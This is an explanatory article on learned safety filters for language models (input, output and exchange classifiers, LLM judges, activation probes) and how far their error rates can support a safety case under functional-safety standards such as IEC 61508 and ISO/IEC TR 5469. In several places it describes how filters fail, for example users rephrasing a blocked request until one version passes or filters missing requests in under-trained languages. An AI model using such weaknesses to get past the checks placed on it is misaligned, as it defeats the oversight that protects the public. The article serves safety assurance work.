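# What claims a learned safety filter can support in a safety case

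## What a learned safety filter is and what a safety case is

A learned safety filter is a model trained to screen an AI system's inputs or outputs so that the system can block harmful ones. Companies that offer large language models (AI systems that answer requests in ordinary language) add filters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not work reliably enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer that relies on a filter will want to cite it in the safety case, and how much the filter strengthens the case depends on what anyone can know about its behaviour.

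Engineers also call filters guardrails or safety classifiers. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. That definition covers hand-written rules as well as trained models. Llama Guard, an early trained example, is a language model that Meta adapted to sort another model's inputs and outputs into user-specified categories. Dong and colleagues wrote that it "lacks guaranteed reliability" because its results depend on how well the underlying model interprets the categories.

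### How a filter reaches a decision

A learned safety filter gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the item resembles the harmful examples in the filter's training data. An item may be a request to the guarded model (the AI model whose inputs or outputs the filter screens), the model's response, or both together. The operator chooses a threshold τ beforehand, and the filter blocks item x if its score s(x) ≥ τ and otherwise lets it through. An item that scores 0.9 ranks above one that scores 0.8, but a score of 0.9 does not in general mean a 90% chance of harm.

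Many systems use two thresholds and handle scores between them separately. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev in a system that blocks requests scoring at or above the upper threshold and passes those below the lower one. For the rest, the system lets the guarded model answer, then scores the answer. The guarded model answered 774 of the study's 970 prompts, and only 79 of those had scores from 0.30 up to 0.90, so the extra check would rarely run with thresholds there. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind sent cases in the middle band to a large language model for a second opinion. Their system consulted that model about 8% of the time and made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. An operator can also send these cases to human reviewers, who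 are slower.

A system can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. For example, when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system passes the request to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The filter learns to assign scores from labelled examples, and the labels follow a policy, the written rules for what the filter should block. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Fable 5 has four categories. Writing ransomware is prohibited use, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) is high-risk dual use, scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. The company wants the filter to block everything in the first two categories and accepts that it will also block a large fraction of the third. Blocking a professional tester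 with a signed contract is therefore correct under the policy. Any error rate for a filter depends on choices like these, because the policy defines what counts as harmful.

### Types of filter

An input filter scores the request before the guarded model answers, as Jev does in its simplest set-up. This takes little compute, but the request alone doesn't reliably predict whether the interaction will be unsafe, since the guarded model may refuse or give a harmless answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that when classifiers saw only the prompt, 46 to 49% of the interactions they blocked were unsafe, so more than half were safe. This test is a little unfair to input filters, because the study had trained its classifiers on prompts together with full responses.

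An output filter scores a model's response. OpenAI's Moderation API is a current example, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure how harmful a model's responses are. For each response, the API returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment and violence, plus a yes-or-no flag for each category. OpenAI does not expose the threshold behind the flags, so an outside reviewer cannot check it.

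An output filter that sees only the response can miss harmful responses that look innocent without the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input filter with an output filter of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the response in light of the request while the model is still writing.

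Some filters are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The developer writes a prompt that describes the policy, attaches the conversation and asks for a verdict. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's Claude judge its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns the kind of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. The 78% therefore measures agreement between two classifiers and doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

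The filters that need the least compute, called probes, read the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, trained on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as Beam reads or writes it. It was tested on long records of Beam and other models at work, cut into labelled chunks. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a full language model reading the same material as text, caught 72.7%. A probe learns from one model's internals, so a developer who replaces the guarded model has to train and test the probe again.

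These types overlap. The Google DeepMind filter reads activations and screens only inputs, and the newest system from Cunningham and colleagues combines a probe with a separate language model.

### The two error rates and the threshold

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more items of both kinds, so the miss rate falls and the false-block rate rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

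Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two thresholds, one chosen to flag at most 1% of the harmless records in a calibration set and the other at most 5%. They then applied both thresholds, unchanged, to 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from another source. At the 1% setting the probe missed 32.4% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At the 5% setting it missed 21.3% and flagged 5.7%.

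The same probe, at the same 5% setting, had missed only 6.9% of harmful chunks in the main test, and it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Some of the spread comes from whether results are counted by chunk, request or whole session, since a long session gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. Much of it comes from differences in the test material. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test data and the unit of counting.

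Developers deliberately set thresholds to favour one kind of error over the other. Anthropic's filter blocks some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Unlike changing the threshold, retraining can in principle reduce both false blocks and misses. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic had also rewritten the policy to exempt more benign uses, so the reduction reflects both a better filter and a narrower definition of what to block. Anthropic reported that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content but gave no miss rate.

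### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that a safety case must argue for an outcome, not just list the tests passed or design rules followed. They say reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. In their illustrative sketch, the outcome is that the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million.

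A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that needs support. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results or records from operation, supports the claim. The context fixes the system, users and conditions that the claim covers. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proving it. A defeater is a specific reason why the claim might be false, or why the evidence might fail to support it. A very small case about a filter could run as follows, with the context in the opening words of the claim:

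- Claim: For English text requests to a public chat service, the filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests.
  - Argument: The filter stayed under 5% in a test that resembled real use.
    - Evidence: It missed 80 of 2,000 harmful requests that testers wrote and experts labelled.
    - Assumption: Harmful requests from real users resemble the ones the testers wrote.
      - Defeater: Real users rephrase a blocked request until one version gets through, and the testers tried each request once.

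The defeater doesn't change the test result, but it means the result no longer supports the claim. The developer can run a new test in which people retry, narrow the claim to single attempts, or leave the doubt on record for whoever decides about deployment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised an objection of this kind to part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's evidence was a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. The survey results were real, but in METR's view they provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

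Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that a set of safeguards meets a standard that the company wrote for itself. According to Buhl and colleagues, a full safety case would also have to show that meeting such a standard keeps the risk acceptable. A filter is also only one part of a system. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist that a safety case cover the models, ordinary software and human operators together, in the setting where people use them. A claim about a filter therefore sits low in the safety case and supports broader claims above it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues also concede that we lack robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate.

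### A filter in an invented deployment

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of which are harmful under its policy. An input filter with a 5% miss rate and a 0.5% false-block rate screens every request.

Of the 100 harmful requests, the filter blocks 95 and misses 5. Of the 999,900 harmless ones it blocks 0.5%, or about 5,000. That makes about 5,095 blocks a day, of which 95 are correct, a little under 2%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

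share of blocks that are correct = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

With π = 0.0001, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1,000 of the day's requests were harmful instead of 100, about 16% of the filter's blocks would be correct at the same error rates. The share of correct blocks will therefore be much lower in traffic like this than on a test set with a high proportion of harmful items.

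Other summary figures make the filter look better than it is. It decides correctly on 99.5% of requests, but a filter that blocked nothing would be correct on 99.99%. The 5 misses a day add up to about 1,800 a year. The operator can find the 95 correct blocks by reading through all the blocked requests, but would have to search some 995,000 passed requests a day to find the misses.

Moving the threshold changes all of these counts. The middle row below shows the filter as described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

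| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2% | 2% | 2 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| As set | 5% | 0.5% | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Higher | 15% | 0.1% | 15 | about 1,000 | 7.8% |

The lower threshold prevents three more misses a day and denies 15,000 more harmless users an answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on what harm a miss can lead to, which error rates don't measure. Real filters can block a smaller share of harmless requests than the invented one does. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the share of flagged traffic to 0.05%.

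The arithmetic holds only if the error rates are correct and the filter checks every request, and a reviewer can't take either for granted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic had disclosed in one of its own risk reports. The invented filter's developer might want to claim that the filter runs on every request, that it missed 5% of harmful requests in a test, that it will miss no more than 5% next month, that a determined attacker cannot get past it, or that it makes the service acceptably safe. Which of these claims could a careful reviewer accept, and on what evidence?

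## How safety standards treat machine-learned components

Engineers who design automatic protection for chemical plants, railways and factory machines have had to answer similar questions for decades. Their most general rules are in IEC 61508, a standard the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A typical protective system closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

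IEC 61508 was not written with trained models in mind. In 2024 the IEC and ISO published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report repeats the order of priority in IEC 61508: first make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests is an attempt at a safe design, while a filter is a guard and can reasonably be compared to a pressure valve.

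### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs by chance over time, as when a relay wears out. Engineers can count such failures across thousands of identical relays, estimate their rate and calculate how often the whole system will fail. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists reliable hardware, redundant parts and regular checks for faults as the remedies.

TR 5469 uses the IEC's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. For example, a program that converts units wrongly will do so in every copy whenever the same conditions arise. A backup computer running the same program makes the same mistake, so this kind of redundancy doesn't help.

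IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate whether the system meets a numerical target for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, it requires them to write a specification, review the design against it, test, control every change and keep records, with stricter techniques where more is at stake. The numerical targets come in four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 1 is the least demanding.

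The IEC concedes in the 2010 edition of its standard that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer who has met all the standard's requirements may still claim that a safety function meets its numerical target. For software, this claim rests on the development process. The IEC bases its requirements for avoiding systematic faults on practical experience in industry, which comes largely from hand-written software.

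### Why a trained model's errors are systematic

A filter doesn't wear out. If it scores a request below the threshold today, it will generally do so tomorrow, and so will every copy of it. Suppose a filter trained mostly on English misses Swahili requests for malware. This fits the definition of a systematic failure, because the cause lies in the training data and the developer can remove it only by changing the design, for example by retraining the filter on Swahili examples. Some filters make random choices while they run, so their output for the same request can vary, but the weakness that makes a miss likely is still part of the design.

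Testers can measure a learned filter's miss rate, but that rate depends on the incoming requests as much as on the filter. The misses look like random failures because harmful requests arrive unpredictably and only some get through. TR 5469 similarly observes that models of this kind are often deterministic, yet their output seems probabilistic in a complex environment. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as the temperature, but engineers can list those conditions and keep the relay within them. The operator of a public chat service cannot do the same with users' requests. A user who finds a phrasing that gets through can repeat it all day, so a filter with a measured miss rate of 5% can miss nearly all of that user's harmful requests.

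The remedy for systematic failures also fits trained models badly. When conventional software makes a wrong decision, an engineer can trace it through the code to the faulty line. According to TR 5469, development of machine-learned functions relies less on a specification and more on data, and the parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complicated to understand, analyse and verify. A filter's policy is a kind of specification, but it may leave labellers to decide much of what counts as harmful, and a vague specification can make it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety. For these reasons, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI when TR 5469 came out, and some explicitly forbade it.

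### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sets no requirements, and it presents its classification scheme as an example. The scheme sorts each use of AI in two ways, one of which is by usage level. This level, from A1 to D, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function, which is the action that keeps the system safe. The chat service examples in the right-hand column below do not come from TR 5469.

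| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A filter blocks requests, and the safety case relies on it |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model looks for signs that the filter has stopped working and alerts an engineer |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model writes keyword rules that later block requests |
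| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A language model helps write a program that displays alerts to human reviewers |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A filter stops some harmful requests, but the risk would be acceptable without it |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and, because of isolation, cannot affect it | A model on a separate system summarises customer feedback |

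The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the standards are not enough and no known methods achieve that reduction.

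Different parts of one filter can fall into different classes. The code that compares a score with a threshold is ordinary software and belongs in class I. TR 5469 also puts the program libraries underneath a neural network in class I, but describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or III. Parameters set by hand count as class I, and learned parameters can too if engineers have analysed and verified them. A list of banned phrases would qualify, and a scoring formula with ten weights might. Even the simplest probes may not qualify, despite their short formulas, because their inputs are the activations of a large network and reading a probe's weights doesn't reveal what it responds to.

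Combining usage level and class gives the following result.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Find an appropriate set of requirements for the usage level | No adequate set of properties and methods known as of 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development. This condition rules out a filter that keeps adjusting itself to live traffic, but allows one that its developer retrains every month and tests before release.

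### Relying on a filter or treating it as extra

Under TR 5469, the same filter can be at level A1 or level C, depending on the safety case. If the case needs the filter to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the filter is at A1, because it blocks requests automatically as part of the safety function. Level C applies if the filter clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

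A reviewer can check a claim to level C by removing the filter from the safety case and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose the developer of the invented chat service argues that the guarded model can safely receive 5 harmful requests a day but not 100. The filter is then at A1. If the guarded model refuses so reliably that even 100 a day are acceptable, the filter can be at C. The developer can't put the filter at C to avoid the requirements for A1 and then count the 95 blocked requests as a reason the service is safe. An outage such as the 11-month gap in filtering that Constantin reported would undermine a case with the filter at A1 but should not undermine one with the filter at C.

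Level C still brings obligations. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A filter placed ahead of human reviewers does this by reducing the number of harmful conversations they have to catch. If the hypothetical filter stopped working, the reviewers would face 20 times as many. HSE advises designers of industrial plants to account for the failure rates of such supporting systems and to keep those systems separate from the safety system. According to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, operators have a legal duty to keep the equipment in good working order even where a safety function reduces risk by a factor of ten or less, which puts it below SIL 1.

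### Class II or class III

Many of the newest filters are, or contain, large language models, and there is a good argument for putting these filters in class III. Nobody can predict their decisions by inspecting their parameters. Their input can be anything a person types, and the policies they apply contain terms that experts interpret differently. Some users also try to defeat them.

There is also an argument for class II. Developers can state the properties they need, such as a low miss rate in each policy category, and they have methods for working towards them, including tests on labelled examples, red teams and monitoring. They can also narrow the claim, for example to English requests on a short list of subjects.

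Class II requires that the additional methods achieve "the necessary risk reduction", so the class depends on how much reduction the safety case needs. ISO's guidance for the car industry, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supports this reading because it relates the class to the complexity of the problem as well as to the technology. A filter built on a language model could then be class II for the claim that it stops most harmful requests from ordinary users, and class III for the claim that a determined attacker cannot get past it. Until the developer has named the additional methods and shown that they are sufficient, it is safer to presume class III.

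A developer with a class III filter has few options under this scheme. Moving the filter from A1 to C doesn't help, because the scheme has no adequate methods for class III at either level. The filter can't move to D, because a filter that blocks requests affects safety by design. The developer can keep the filter running, but has no recognised way to claim credit for it. The remaining options are to make a smaller claim, use a simpler filter or find the risk reduction elsewhere in the system.

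For a class II filter, TR 5469 provides a procedure for finding the additional requirements, the "three-stage realization principle". It divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and the processing that produces outputs. For each stage the developer lists desirable properties, relates them to more specific topics, chooses methods that address those topics and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. For a filter, with invented numbers, the result might look like this:

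- Data acquisition: the examples should cover the whole policy. Two experts independently label a sample from every category, and the developer accepts the data if they agree on 95% of the labels.
- Knowledge induction: the filter should recognise a harmful request in other words. Testers reword known examples, and the developer accepts the filter if the miss rate rises by no more than one percentage point.
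- Processing: the filter should check every request. Engineers compare the service's logs with the filter's logs, and the developer accepts the system if no request has bypassed the filter.

An overall argument, such as an assurance case, then has to connect these criteria to a general rule about acceptable risk. One such rule, ALARP, requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, GAMAB, which takes its name from a French phrase, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what came before.

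The three stages are fairly easy to complete, but the overall argument is hard to make. The procedure includes no justification for treating 95% agreement between experts, rather than 90% or 99%, as enough to make a chat service acceptably safe. The first stage is also a problem for filters built on language models. Their developers usually start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, often by another company, and can examine only the examples added afterwards.

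### Why a 5% miss rate does not earn an integrity level

A developer who looks up the integrity levels may think the invented filter already qualifies for one. The levels have two sets of bands, one for safety functions that are rarely needed and one for those needed often or continuously. A draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), gives both sets, and a recent wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics has the same figures.

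| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act, which for a filter is the arrival of a harmful request. A 5% miss rate is a failure probability of 0.05 on demand, which is within the low-demand band for SIL 1. But HSE describes low demand as no more than one demand a year, and the invented service receives 100 harmful requests a day, or 36,500 a year, so the high-demand column applies. The filter misses five of those requests a day, or about 0.2 dangerous failures per hour. The ceiling for SIL 1 is 0.00001 per hour, so the filter exceeds it by a factor of about 20,000.

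The two columns roughly agree when there is one demand a year. A function that fails on one demand in ten then fails 0.1 times a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, almost exactly the ceiling for SIL 1 in the other column. With more demands, the same failure probability produces more failures. In general

dangerous failures per hour = miss rate × demands per hour.

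If 100 harmful requests arrived a day, or 4.2 an hour, the filter would have to miss fewer than about one in 420,000 to stay below the ceiling, which is less than one miss every 11 years. A filter with a 5% miss rate would stay below it only if harmful requests arrived less than twice a year.

Most misses may not be dangerous, since the guarded model may refuse or the user may do nothing with the answer. But even if only one miss in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate would still be about 20 times the ceiling.

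A better reply is to narrow the safety function to the most serious requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. If the service received only one of these a year, the low-demand column would apply and a failure probability of 0.05 would be in the right band. The developer would then need a miss rate for those requests, which may be far from the 5% measured across all harmful requests. Someone who wants a weapon is also unlikely to stop after one blocked attempt, and each new attempt counts as another demand.

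Missing only one harmful request in a million would not by itself qualify a filter for a safety integrity level. The failure-rate bands are targets, and the IEC noted in the 1997 draft that engineers can check them with reliability calculations only for hardware. For systematic failures, engineers have to use qualitative techniques and judgement, and meet every requirement in the standard. A class III filter can't meet them all, and a class II filter can do so only with additional requirements.

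A supplier could truthfully say that a filter runs on "SIL 2 hardware" without providing any evidence that the filter's outputs are correct. The draft scope of the standard's third edition, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, allows integrity levels for hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. It does not allow a final SIL for only part of a safety function, and a filter is usually only a part because something else has to act on its output.

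### Road vehicles and aircraft

A car's pedestrian detector can miss a person in low sun even though no part is broken and the software runs as its programmers intended. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers such hazards. In the standard's terms, the detector has a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. Developers have to identify triggering conditions, test the vehicle in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

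ISO 21448's concept of a triggering condition describes a filter's misses well. The filter works as built, but an unusual phrasing or language causes the miss. The concept doesn't cover intent. A triggering condition such as low sun is accidental, while some of a filter's users deliberately look for its weak spots. ISO 21448 includes misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes deliberate attacks.

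ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's guidance on AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. It sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project has to write for itself. It does not give detailed requirements for keeping the remaining risk acceptably low, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The evidence includes safety requirements for the AI system, a safety analysis of the datasets, test results and data from vehicles in use. Developers re-evaluate the argument periodically while the vehicles are on the road, and a retrained model has to go through validation and approval again.

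ISO/PAS 8800 covers both AI that performs a vehicle function directly and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. Its drafters relate these uses to levels A1, A2 and C. A learned safety filter is a safety mechanism in this sense, so the guidance is a close parallel, although it applies only to systems on board vehicles. Vehicle regulators are at an earlier stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a draft reference document of May 2026 that sets out six categories of risk across the life of an AI system, including faulty specification, such as a wrong definition of the intended use.

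UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, relies on argument more than the other standards do. The developer must present a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, including training data and the ways machine learning can fail. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a detector. Independent assessors check whether the case is complete and well supported, and the developer tracks performance indicators after release. A filter's developer could adopt this approach almost unchanged, but the result would depend heavily on the assessors because no fixed threshold limits what they may accept.

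Aviation authorities have stayed closer to the older approach of relying on a disciplined development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance centers on learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform adequately on new data. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate, and verify the trained model again after installing it in its final software and hardware. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have jointly drafted a similar process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that stop learning before they enter service.

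A filter's developer could follow many of these steps, such as keeping test data separate, but would struggle to describe the operating conditions. For an aircraft's camera system, those conditions might be runways of certain sizes, seen from certain distances and angles in certain weather. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for everything people might type. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A filter that decides on a million requests a day, while people review only a few, is closer to the systems EASA left out.

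### Standards in preparation

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 brings AI into the standard itself. IEC (2025), a draft of the edition's definitions, uses the term "software technology classes" for what others call artificial intelligence. Under the draft scope from BSI, the standard would apply on its own to class I software and in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II software. The scope includes no such provision for class III software, so a filter in that class would have no route to an integrity level. Voting on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

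How class II filters are treated therefore depends on TS 22440. It is to have three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, which TR 5469 does not, but it ranks below a full international standard. According to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*, developers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, describes a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on April 11, 2026, which is the latest recorded step. At that stage national bodies are still commenting on the text, and later drafts can change it considerably.

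TS 22440 may help filter developers less than they hope, because it appears to cover attackers in little depth. The proposal for Part 2 includes only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. The draft scope of IEC 61508 similarly requires developers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to separate security standards for how to address those actions. This division makes sense for a chemical plant, where equipment and chemistry cause most dangerous pressure rises and sabotage is rare. But the demands on a filter come from people who send harmful requests, many of whom are trying to get past it.

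None of these documents addresses filters for language models directly, and their basic definitions fit such filters only in part. TR 5469 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Help with building a weapon can lead to harm in this sense, while harassment and many kinds of fraud mostly fall outside it. Safety functions typically protect people from machinery, plant or vehicles, and a chat service fits awkwardly among these. A developer can still use the distinction between random and systematic failures, the usage levels and the classes to organise a safety case. But a statement that a filter "follows TR 5469" would mean little, because the report contains no requirements to meet.

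## How assurance-case methods turn a filter into testable claims

The developer of a class II filter has to argue how its test criteria connect to acceptable risk, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not supply that argument. Assurance-case methods offer a notation for the argument, a list of documents to produce and some guidance on wording claims precisely. The wording matters most, because many statements about filters are too vague to disprove by testing.

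### Two notations

The simpler notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the small case about English text requests already follows. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in CAE as a rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the same content as a diagram. Claims become goals, arguments become strategies and evidence becomes solutions. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, and another symbol marks goals that still lack support, so a reviewer can find the gaps quickly. Engineers also reuse GSN diagrams as patterns, with blanks in curly brackets for the details of each system, but a developer can fill in every blank without having good evidence for any goal.

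### AMLAS and the scope of the claim

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-developed set of patterns for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a pattern to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in total. In the journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not large language models. A filter is a classifier, so the stages fit it better than they fit the model it guards.

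In Stage 1, the developer sets the scope by describing the system, its environment and the component, listing the system's safety requirements, and recording which of them the component must meet. The component's requirements do not include a metric yet. For the invented chat service, one might be that the filter shall stop requests for malware before the guarded model answers them. The developer may require less of the filter if other safeguards or human reviewers also help meet the system's safety requirements.

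Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful human driver. They combine this with the number of signs on the road and the camera's frame rate to derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The detector can miss some frames because each sign appears in many of them. With a filter, repetition instead helps a user who is trying to get past it, because they can try again after failing.

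Filter developers seldom have the numbers for such a derivation. Nobody has agreed how many answered malware requests a year are acceptable, and the operator doesn't know how many arrive. Developers may be tempted to use the miss rate the filter already achieves as the requirement. Following AMLAS will not expose this error, because its first pattern assumes that the system's safety requirements are right.

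### Requirements when the policy is the specification

In stage 2 the developer turns the allocated requirement into requirements for the model, explains why they capture the original intent, and has experts or a simulation check them. Under AMLAS, these should include at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of 0.90, and require it to hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage. A filter's list might cover languages, misspellings, encodings and long conversations.

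Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one number. Filter developers often report F1, which similarly combines misses and false blocks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own input filter, gives the smaller version an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100. That version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. A safety case needs the two error rates separately, because F1 can stay the same while misses rise and false blocks fall.

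A harder problem is that a filter has no specification apart from its policy and its labelled examples. An engineer who doubts the label on a photograph can go back to the junction and look for the sign, but someone who doubts the label on a request can only reread the policy or ask another expert. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. The strictest policy prohibited a picture of a couple embracing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public benchmarks and existing filters also follow inconsistent policies, especially for requests. A filter may therefore score poorly on a benchmark only because the two follow different policies.

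A filter can fail to follow a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The filter often failed to flag targeted insults as rude, even though the policy defined that category. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, applied the definition correctly.

People also apply the same policy differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes, each of which needs a different remedy:

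- Operational failure: labellers misunderstand the task. Some raters who were supposed to judge only a model's response marked safe responses as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Clearer instructions and quality control can fix this.
- Policy ambiguity: the policy leaves a case open, such as whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful message. The policy's writers have to decide.
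- Value pluralism: labellers understand the policy and still disagree about what is harmful. Someone has to choose whose judgement counts, and the safety case should record that choice.

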